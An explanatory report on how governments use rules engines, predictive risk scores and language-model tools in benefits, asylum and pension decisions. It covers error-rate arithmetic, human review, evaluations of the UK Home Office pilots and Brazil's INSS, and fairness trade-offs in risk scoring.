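# Automated decision models in government and their effects on speed, human control and citizens' rights

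## How decision models are used in government

An automated decision model is software whose output decides, or helps an official decide, something about a person or a policy. Governments use them to calculate benefits, flag claims that may contain errors, sort visa applications and estimate the effects of changes in the law. The practice is older than the current interest in AI. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how the Dutch student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions, and after a new law in 1986 the computer decided applications without them. Governments now also use models that learn patterns from past cases, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

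### One claim, followed through

A hypothetical benefits claim shows where governments use this software. Maria works irregular shifts in a warehouse and raises two children alone. She applies online for help with her rent, enters her wages and uploads her payslips. The government may then pay, refuse or investigate her claim.

Maria may begin by asking the agency's chatbot whether she qualifies, and the language model that writes the reply may get it wrong. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which suggested to business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also work in the background, comparing Maria's payslips with the figures on her form. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated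 such a tool for food benefits in the United States. The tool could catch a mistyped wage but not a second job that Maria never mentioned, because the documents would not show it. The simulation assumed, rather than measured, how often the tool would catch errors that the documents do show. Agentic AI, which carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step, might also fetch Maria's tax record, write to her for a missing payslip and update the file.

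A rules engine is software that applies conditions written by people, without learning from data. It calculates a benefit amount if an applicant's income is below the limit and issues a refusal if it isn't. The benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way.

A predictive model may also score the claim. Its builders fit it to past cases so that it can score new ones for a future or hidden outcome, in this case the chance that Maria is receiving too much. A high score sends her file to an inspector.

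A policy simulation estimates how a policy change would affect a population. Suppose that, before Maria opened the form, the ministry had used one to compare several income limits and had chosen the limit that fitted its budget. The rules engine now uses that limit.

Rystrøm and colleagues sort public-sector systems into five classes, according to what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Rules engines are "hand-coded" systems. Anyone with access can read their rules, but thousands of rules may interact in ways nobody can follow. Readable rules can also be unfair. For example, a rule that rejects anyone out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave. Predictive models are either "glass-box" or "black-box". Experts can read the learned logic of a glass-box model, such as the one that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1 to 20 for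 the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors have to feed test cases to a black-box model and watch the results, because even experts cannot read its logic. Language models are "general-purpose" systems, which an outside company has usually trained on data the agency cannot inspect. Overseers of "agentic" systems have to watch actions as they happen instead of judging a finished output. Policy simulations have no separate class because the scheme groups systems by how they work, not by their purpose.

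These distinctions affect how broadly any piece of evidence applies. Of the 91 highly cited papers that Rystrøm and colleagues examined, 50 gave too little detail to classify the system they studied, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence supported.

### From past cases to a score

The French family benefit offices, the Caf, pay benefits to 13.8 million households each month. Their *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes how they built the predictive model they began using that January.

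The builders needed past cases with known answers, and they took 12,000 files that inspectors had checked for the agency's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Chance alone had selected these files. Had the builders used files that inspectors already found suspicious, the model would have learned from a skewed group. Next they fixed the target, meaning the outcome to predict: an overpayment of at least €600 in total, running for at least six months. Of the sampled files, 18% had one. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic of a household a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

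p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₇x₁₇))

Each x is a fact about the household, such as whether it includes a student child, and each b is the weight that best fits the checked files. The builders left out sex, nationality and home address. They also froze the weights for several years so that the results of new checks would not feed back into the model. A second version, with fewer variables, has been used since the state began to pre-fill income declarations.

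A score affects a case only once the agency has set a threshold, the score above which it treats cases differently. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 claims, of which 1,800 contain a large overpayment, the same share as in the French sample. The agency sets its threshold so that the model flags 500 claims. The other counts in this example are invented.

| | Large overpayment | No large overpayment | Total |
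|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 1,500 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

The 200 people the model flags who have no large overpayment are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone without the trait, which is 200 out of 8,200, or 2.4%. The 1,500 people whose overpayments the model misses are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of everyone with the trait, which is 1,500 out of 1,800, or 83%. The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flagged people who do not have the trait. That share is 200 out of 500, or 40%, and it tends to grow as the trait becomes rarer.

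If the agency lowers the threshold until the model flags 2,000 claims, and 900 of them contain a large overpayment, the false negative rate falls to 50%. But the number of people who face a check that finds no large overpayment rises from 200 to 1,100, and the false positive rate rises to 13%.

No formula can determine the better threshold, which depends on how much a check burdens the agency and Maria, and how much everyone else loses when an overpayment is missed. In practice, the threshold often depends on the number of inspectors. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of risk-based review, staff start with the riskiest file and work down the list until their hours run out. French inspectors also see files in descending order of score, and Cnaf (2025), the national fund above the local offices, has confirmed that the great majority of the files they check come from the top 5%.

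Moving the threshold also changes who gets checked. Under the previous French model, from 2018, single parents like Maria accounted for 27% of large, long-lasting overpayments but 49% of the top 1% of scores. The agency says the variables track features of the benefits, some of which produce more errors than others, rather than social groups as such. Its opponents have gone to court. In a statement published by the European anti-racism network ENAR (2026), they report that France's rights ombudsman confirmed serious discrimination in the algorithm.

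### What to predict

Choosing the target is as much a policy decision as choosing the threshold. The French target leaves out underpayments, where the agency owes the claimant money. Members of the agency's ethics committee raised this omission because mistakes happen in both directions. According to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the agency replied that 90% of underpayments are corrected over time anyway, against 40% of overpayments. That is a valid reason, but an agency more concerned about people missing out could weigh it differently, since a quarter of the money that French checks of all kinds corrected in 2024 was owed to claimants. Keeping the €600 figure from 2018 was also a choice, and it now covers more people because benefits have risen with inflation.

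Sometimes what a model predicts is a poor proxy for what the agency cares about. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites the example of a widely used American healthcare algorithm that used predicted spending on patients to measure their need. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

A subtler problem is that past decisions affect the outcomes a model learns from. Child-protection staff want to know what will happen to a child if they do not step in, but their records include both children they helped and children they did not. Where help worked, the records show good outcomes, so a model trained on them will give low risk scores to the very children whom help protects. In statistical notation, staff need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics X, but the model estimates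 E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past practice. One remedy is to train the model only on cases without intervention. This works if X captures everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if some children of every type went without intervention.

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code, so Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 of them would handle the problem without being told to. The six earlier models never did in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer ones did in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses, but in 78% of responses to an employment task. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. For the newer models, a short description of how decisions affect outcomes was generally enough. Analysts can therefore easily get code that handles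 the problem if they already know to ask for it.

Even an accurate risk score may be the wrong basis for offering help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes ranking people by risk from ranking them by how much an intervention would change their outcome. In one study of unemployed claimants, the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to the size of that change. An agency may still have reasonable moral grounds for serving those at highest risk first, and benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. But this is a choice of principle that better data will not settle.

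### Decisions about a person and decisions about everyone

A refusal of Maria's claim would be an administrative decision, which *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) defines as a legally binding decision about what is lawful in one case for one person or firm. Public bodies also take decisions of general scope, as *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* notes, and policy simulations inform these. When the ministry compares income limits, it is not deciding anyone's claim, so Maria has no obvious way to appeal against its forecast as she could against a refusal.

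Yet a forecast can turn into a rule for individuals in one step. American states will soon have to pay part of the cost of food benefits if payment errors reach 6% of the total. Chohlas-Wood describes a state that used historical data to project that extra reviews before payment, targeted by three simple rules, would cut its error rate by about 25%. That figure describes the whole caseload, but the rules select particular households for review. Chohlas-Wood's own results could be used the same way. In the median jurisdiction, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with language-model flags. A state that acted on this comparison would also be deciding which families get the extra check, and a good average result would not show how the rule treats a household like Maria's.

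### Where the official stands

A reviewer is the official meant to check a model's output before or after it takes effect. Reviewers override the model when they replace its output with a different decision. They have more or less control depending on where in the process the agency puts them.

**Approving each case.** The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s formally approved each case, but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists what would make the approval real: reviewers are trained in the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result before it reaches the person. Reviewers also need time. In the state that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check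 a household's income, and a broader check took about seven and a half minutes in timing exercises. Broader checks of 10,000 claims would therefore take about 1,250 hours.

After 1986, a Dutch official looked at a student's grant application only if the student objected. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on objections from the people whose cases need review, and on officials having the power to change the outcome. Officials can lose that power when a procedure is automated. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed this under the automated system that replaced the old procedure.

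An official who checks a random sample of finished cases can learn how often the system makes mistakes. The official needs an independent way to find the right answer, such as interviewing the claimant again, and the power to change the system and reopen old cases. These checks do little for claimants whose cases are not sampled. For that reason, occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement in a decision under the ICO draft.

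When humans only set the rules, the people in control are the lawyers and programmers who turn a statute into software. They need to understand both the statute and the software, they need time to test the result before it goes live, and somebody must be able to overrule them. They have considerable discretion. The designers of the Dutch student finance system, for example, coded a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court rejected. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's visa triage system, argues more generally that such systems often move discretion to other people and stages without removing it.

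Requiring human approval for each action is hardest with AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It recommends combining approval at fixed checkpoints for risky or irreversible steps with live monitoring and review in batches, and setting looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

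### The case for and the case against

Speed is the usual argument for decision models. A rules engine can settle in seconds what an official used to decide by hand, though this may shorten only one step of the process without getting claimants their money sooner. Consistency is the older argument. Dutch grants officers once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head refused a student whom he had seen arrive by car. A rules engine would apply such criteria only if someone wrote them into it, but similar people may still get different decisions if their records are messy. Supporters also hope that models will catch errors before they become debts and prompt offers of support before a crisis. Chohlas-Wood suggests that review before payment could help in this way, but that false flags could also delay benefits and bring new demands for paperwork.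 The simulation measured neither effect, and doing so would require trials with real claimants.

Critics argue that an error in code affects every claimant it is applied to until somebody notices, whereas a careless official harms only the people whose cases they handle. If neither the claimant nor the official can find out why a score was high, the claimant also has little way of knowing what to contest. The standard reply is that a person checks the output, but people tend to accept automated advice without enough checking (automation bias), and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Judging whether human review works requires knowing how often reviewers override a model when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right.

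## Agency trials that measure decision time

An agency that says its software makes decisions faster could mean any of four things: staff spend fewer minutes on each case, the agency decides more cases per month, applicants wait less time between applying and getting an answer, or applicants get a correct final decision sooner, counting any time spent on appeal. Software that improves one measure may barely improve another, or may make it worse.

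In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an asylum claim takes a caseworker eight hours, and a tool saves 23 of those 480 minutes. Each caseworker could then decide about 5% more claims. If 60,000 claims are waiting and the agency decides 5,000 a month without the tool, it would clear the queue in 11.4 months instead of 12, so the last person in line would get a decision about two and a half weeks earlier. Even this gain assumes that staff spend the saved time on other claims, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of interpreters, holds the claims up.

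It also assumes that the decision is right. If the agency wrongly refuses someone after six months, and the appeal takes another 60 weeks, the right answer arrives after about 20 months. A careful decision after nine months would have been much faster. British asylum appeals now take roughly 60 weeks, according to an account of a parliamentary committee's findings by the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service.

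In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tried out two language-model tools on asylum claims and measured how many minutes staff spent. Staff time is the easiest of these effects to measure in a short trial.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers separate pilots, in different offices, of two tools for British asylum caseworkers. Neither tool recommends a decision. After interviewing a claimant, a caseworker works from a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more, which the Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns into a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool works like a chatbot, answering the caseworker's questions by finding and summarising the ministry's notes on conditions in the claimant's country.

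| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average saving per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

The percentage implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The 37-minute saving consists of about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office does not give this saving as a percentage, so it is hard to judge what share of the total search time it represents.

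The ministry measured these savings against a comparison group, which is more than many agencies do. But the caseworkers recorded their own times, and the ministry chose available offices rather than typical ones. It does not say how it decided which caseworkers got a tool, so the two groups may have differed in speed from the start. For policy search, at least, both groups handled a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, which makes it less likely that one group had easier cases.

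Reviewers used Calibre, the ministry's quality assurance system, to score a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld similar proportions in both groups and traced none of the faults in the summary pilot to the tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect decision quality. It did not publish how many decisions the reviewers checked.

A bigger problem with applying the summary result to everyday use is that technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could see it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot didn't measure how much time caseworkers would save, or how many mistakes they would make, if they received the faulty summaries too. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' screening time. Even if screening took no time, the average saving would fall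 to about 21 minutes once the 9% of cases without a usable summary were counted.

Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it contained the right amount of information. Some interviewees saved little time because the summaries did not point to the relevant passages in the transcript. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. None of the interviewees thought a summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence because people may not notice when they rely on a tool.

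When the ministry published these results, its press release, quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, said the technology could save "up to an hour per case". This projection matches the sum of 23 and 37 minutes, but no group in the pilots used both tools together, and some of the time saved by one might overlap with the time saved by the other. An even less certain projection comes from English planning. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, a prototype in early testing at three councils "aims" to cut the average decision on a home extension from eight weeks to four. That goal does concern the applicant's wait, but it is not a measured result.

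### How many extra errors would cancel the saving

Time saved on a first decision is worth less if more decisions have to be redone. Let s be the minutes a tool saves per case, c the minutes of staff time it takes to correct a wrong decision, and d the rise in the share of decisions that are wrong. The saving disappears when d × c = s, or:

d = s / c

With s = 23 and c = 600, d is 0.038, or about 3.8 percentage points. Over 1,000 cases, the tool saves 23,000 minutes, and about 38 extra wrong decisions would cancel that saving. The 600 minutes are an assumption, meant to cover work such as a second interview, a new decision and an appeal. The break-even point depends heavily on this assumption and on any time staff spend checking the tool's output.

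| Minutes to correct a wrong decision | Break-even rise if the tool saves 23 minutes | Break-even rise if 10 of those minutes go on checking |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 600 | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,200 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |

Caseworkers already make errors. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, the report of Britain's independent borders inspector, found that 6% of routinely sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were rated "unsatisfactory and wrong". A rise of 3.8 points would take that share to about 10%.

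The summary pilot was too small to rule out a rise in errors big enough to wipe out the whole saving. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and found about 6% of decisions wrong, the margin of error on the difference in error rates between the two groups would have been about 5.5 percentage points either way. An equally large fall in errors, which would have doubled the tool's value, could also easily have gone unnoticed.

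Calibre scores are also less reliable than they appear. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. The inspectors could not reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers checked the specialists' assessments of decisions, only 38% scored as satisfactory.

The formula counts only staff time, so it omits the harm to a refugee who is wrongly refused and the cost of housing that person during an appeal. It also assumes that someone eventually corrects each error, which is unlikely for wrongful grants because the claimant has no reason to appeal. In a small check in 2025, a Home Office team found that 37 of 47 sampled grants did not contain enough evidence to support a decision.

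### From pilot to everyday use

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. That month the inspectorate surveyed caseworkers about the AI tools they had used, and some had used tools other than these two. Of the 137 who gave an opinion on productivity, 55 agreed that AI had helped, 38 disagreed and 44 were neutral. This is weak support given a saving of 37 minutes per case, but many of the caseworkers had only just received the tool.

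Members of Parliament then pressed ministers for more evidence. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer from March 2026, the minister responsible, Alex Norris (2026), repeated the savings of 23 and 37 minutes and added that the summary tool was not yet in operation and that staff were working on an assistant for writing letters. Asked in April about validation and error rates, Norris again gave the pilot's figures, including the 9% of summaries removed, and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. Later that month, an MP asked how the ministry would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that the summary tool was now operational, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He did not say that anyone would screen each summary, as specialists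 had in the pilot.

Specialists instead examined a sample of 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed there too. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, contrasts these results with the 9% in the pilot.

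The comparison is less reliable than it seems because the test changed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the ministry's explanation that a summary now fails if it doesn't help the reader get oriented in a case or if it scores badly for consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out important facts, but a low score for that cannot make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new test could therefore be stricter in one way and more lenient in another. The share of summaries that specialists checked is also uncertain. Campaigners put it at 0.3%, but they based this on an estimate of 70,000 cases because the ministry has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Still, a caseworker today can receive a faulty summary that nobody has checked, which the pilot was set up to prevent.

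Illingworth also sees a tension in the official position. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document, but caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reading the transcript, so in Illingworth's view the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. Caseworkers could also have read the whole transcript faster because they already knew what it was about, and some in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Nobody measured how much of each transcript they read, so the 23 minutes could reflect quicker reading, less reading or both.

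Open Rights Group argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that checking the tools' output may use up the time they save, and that errors may add to the court backlog. It also points out that nobody outside the ministry knows whether faulty summaries are more common for some nationalities or languages. These concerns are reasonable, but the first two are predictions, as was the "hour per case" estimate.

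Open Rights Group's later report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, tries to test the efficiency claim against the ministry's own data. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's summary, the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures cover monthly output and part of the applicant's wait, which the pilots did not measure. They do not show that the tools slowed anything down, because other things also changed. The queue had shrunk to 64,426 people by the end of 2025, 63% below its 2023 peak, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*, so there may have been fewer cases ready to decide and a larger share of difficult ones. Staff turnover was also very high. The figures do show that saving minutes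 per case has not visibly raised output.

Better evidence may become available. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the ministry has committed to publishing updated evaluations, and the borders inspector asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. For now, outsiders have little evidence. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a freedom of information ruling, allowed the ministry to withhold material about the evaluation of the pilots. Both tools remain in use, and the ministry does not specifically tell claimants about them.

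### Faster first decisions and the work that follows

Speeding up one stage of a process can slow down another, as Britain had already found without using AI. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) concluded that faster processing had sometimes reduced the quality of decisions, and that improvements in one area had shifted problems to others.

In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour format for the main asylum interview. When inspectors looked at asylum casework in 2021, before there was any time limit, 2.1% of interviews needed a further interview. Tuckett found that 17.74% did between October 2024 and June 2025. The time limit may not explain the whole increase, because the rules for holding further interviews had also changed and the Home Office says it has allowed longer interviews since November 2024. But the inspectors also saw case files in which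 interviewers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had failed to explore important facts.

New appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because an agency that makes more decisions usually makes more refusals. Poor decisions also seem to have contributed. In 2024, 74% of the refusals that a Home Office review unit withdrew before a hearing were incorrect or partly flawed. For many claimants, the first decision did not resolve the claim. According to Civil Service World's *NAO report highlights asylum system failings*, auditors followed 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023 and found that 56% of the claims were still unresolved by late 2025.

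A much larger test comes from Brazil, where software makes the decision itself. The national social security institute, INSS, began deciding some pension claims automatically in 2017. Its main system is a rules engine that combines the applicant's answers on the online form with government records, then grants the claim, refuses it, asks for more documents or passes it on. It can check whether an applicant has attached a certain document, but it does not read the document. A newer component uses machine learning to group similar claims and find more that the institute could decide automatically.

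Automation raised the number of quick refusals far more than the number of quick grants. CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by Brazil's federal comptroller, counted 285,989 automatic grants in 2021 and 455,829 in 2022, a rise of 59%. Automatic refusals rose 326%, from 204,275 to 869,558, and grew from 42% of these automatic decisions to 66%. The auditors linked a higher refusal rate to the introduction of automatic analysis and warned that some of the rules could reject valid claims, leading to more appeals and lawsuits.

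Brazil's federal audit court later reviewed automatic refusals from January to May 2024. It estimated that 10.94% were wrong and a further 28.64% had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal, according to the news site Anota Manaus. Many people therefore got a fast but wrong answer, although this does not prove that the software is worse than the staff, who also refuse valid claims.

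INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), an internal audit, covered automated decisions on six types of benefit in the first half of 2025. The system made 543,419 decisions and refused 280,231 claims. In a sample of 261 refusals, 110 were based on answers that conflicted with the applicant's own attachments or with official records. The auditors blamed the form, which asked for information in ways that applicants misunderstood. An official might have noticed the conflict and asked about it. Some of the 110 applicants may not have been entitled to the benefit, but the system refused their claims without checking whether they were.

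INSS aimed to handle 55% of completed benefit claims automatically in 2025, and its auditors criticised it for concentrating on expansion without improving quality to match. Asked about quantity and quality, INSS (2026) replied that its monitoring gave a conformity score of 84% for 2025, a figure that is not limited to automatic decisions.

It is unclear whether Brazilians now wait less. JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* reports that the audit court found automation had only partly achieved its aims of shorter queues and quicker analysis. INSS finished moving to newer computer systems in 2026, but there was not yet enough evidence to confirm that performance had improved.

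The number of appeals is also not a reliable measure of how many fast decisions were wrong. The audit court found that many people whom INSS refuses never appeal, while others pay a lawyer and go straight to court, as Correio da Manhã (2025) reported. If a claimant gives up after a wrongful refusal, the case still counts as completed quickly. INSS also measured its staff's productivity by the number of claims they processed, which one of the court's members called an incentive to refuse.

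## What formal results say about predicting people's futures

Some limits on predictive models follow from arithmetic alone, whereas the time a tool saves can only be measured in a trial. These limits apply however good the software is.

### When the outcome is rare

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that an agency's model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent claimants. It flags 800 of the 1,000 people committing fraud and 4,950 of the 99,000 who are not. About 86% of the 5,750 people it flags are therefore innocent.

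This happens because innocent claimants outnumber the others by 99 to 1. If 18% of claimants had the trait, as with large overpayments in the French sample, the same error rates would leave only 22% of flagged people innocent. An agency therefore needs to know how common fraud is among its own claimants, as well as the vendor's error rates, to work out how many of its flags will be wrong.

Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent claimants but misses more fraudulent ones. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that the scores of innocent and fraudulent claimants follow two bell curves of equal width.

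| Threshold | Fraudulent claimants flagged | Innocent claimants flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 273 | 99 | 27% |
| High | 564 | 990 | 64% |
| Original | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
| Low | 886 | 9,900 | 92% |

Each time the threshold drops, the number of additional innocent people flagged for each extra case of fraud rises. It is about three when going from the very high threshold to the high one, about 17 from high to the original, and about 58 from the original to low.

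Whether 86% is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Inspectors would find one case of fraud per 100 checks if they picked claimants at random, and about 14 if they used the model. That is a good reason to use the model to choose whom to check, at least if the checks are quick and considerate. But if the agency stopped payments because of a flag alone, about six in seven of the people who lost their money would be innocent.

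### Fairness measures that conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait a model is predicting. When two groups have different base rates, a model that treats them equally by one reasonable measure will usually treat them unequally by another.

Suppose a model gives each claimant in two groups either a high or a low score. In both groups, 50% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score have been overpaid. The model is calibrated because each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. The agency checks everyone with a high score.

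| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 people, 250 overpaid | 250 people, 125 overpaid |
| Low score | 500 people, 50 overpaid | 750 people, 75 overpaid |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700, or 36% | 125 of 800, or 16% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 300, or 17% | 75 of 200, or 38% |

People in group A who have done nothing wrong are more than twice as likely to face a check as those in group B. The agency could equalise the false positive rates by checking only 219 of group A's 500 high scorers. It would then miss 64% of the overpayments in group A, compared with 38% in group B, and would treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

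Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the share of flagged people who have the trait (PPV) is the same in both groups but the base rate (p) differs, the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot both be equal across the groups.

A related theorem applies to the scores themselves, without a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people with the predicted trait have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too.

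The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the trait and y the average score of people with it. In a calibrated model, a group's scores average out to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which gives:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different values of p can have the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Accepting approximate fairness helps little, because a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must also come close to one of the two exceptions.

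These results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova found that the data supported both statements. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's measure could not have equal error rates for both groups.

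An agency cannot cite the theorem to excuse whatever disparity an audit finds, because a badly built model can produce much wider gaps than the base rates make necessary. The theorem is also not a reason to prefer human officials, since Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies to human risk judgements too. They decline to recommend one fairness measure over the others.

The agency still has to choose, and it makes sense to base the choice on what a flag leads to. If a flag leads to an investigation, unequal false positive rates mean that innocent people in one group are investigated more often than innocent people in another. If it leads to extra help, false negatives matter more, because the people the model misses go without that help. An agency can also reduce the harm without changing the score, by making its investigations less burdensome.

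### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole class of "predictive optimization" systems, which use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. This definition excludes rules engines. Strictly, it also excludes models that look for overpayments that already exist, although several of the objections still apply to them.

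Their central objection is that a person's risk does not show what would help, as in the earlier case of the unemployed claimants. Suppose two students have the same high risk of dropping out, one because of failing grades and the other because the family is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first in school but would do nothing for the second. Framing a problem as prediction can also narrow the solutions that officials consider. A score for the risk of missing a court date helps a judge decide whom to detain, but officials who focus on the score may overlook reminding defendants of the date, which one study cited by Wang and colleagues found brings more of them to court.

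Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg and co-authors argued in 2015 that whether to carry an umbrella is such a decision, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Their main policy example was hip and knee replacement for older Americans, where an operation is largely wasted on a patient who dies within the year. They calculated that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

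Wang and colleagues stress that for every futile operation avoided, nearly four people would wait because of a wrong prediction. Wrong predictions again outnumber correct ones because the outcome is rare, but other patients would receive the operations freed up. If all survivors benefited equally, this swap would do more good than harm. Their stronger point is that nobody has shown they do. The model predicts death, but patients also differ in how much pain they are in, how they recover and what risks they will accept.

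The other six objections concern problems that recur when such models go into use:

- **Poor proxies.** The developers of COMPAS could observe new arrests but not new crimes, and heavier policing of Black people distorts arrest records. The recorded base rates in the fairness dispute have the same weakness.
- **Changed populations.** Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, another American pre-trial tool, have a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in its training data. Its thresholds there lead courts to detain too many people.
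- **Low accuracy.** A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis turned out to rank a patient who developed it above one who did not only 63% of the time, against the 76–83% its vendor had claimed.
- **Unequal errors.** Technical fixes can even out some statistics without changing the conditions that made the groups differ.
- **Weak appeals.** Explaining scores and reviewing complaints properly takes staff time, which eats into the promised savings.
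- **Gaming.** A proposed American score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, and so weakened their reason to look after them.

Wang and colleagues found 47 possible applications and examined eight of them against all seven objections. They reported at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations. However, they picked the eight for their serious consequences and wide use, and "partial" evidence could come from a similar system or from their own analysis. The findings show that the objections recur, but not how often they outweigh the benefits.

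An official without a model still has to guess who will drop out or miss court. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, so many of their objections also apply to unaided officials. A fair test would compare a model with whatever it replaces. They cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS tool did. A linear model with two inputs also nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. These results count against COMPAS, but they don't favour unaided judgement over models, because the two-input formula is a predictive model too. They suggest that the main alternative to a complex model is often a simple formula.

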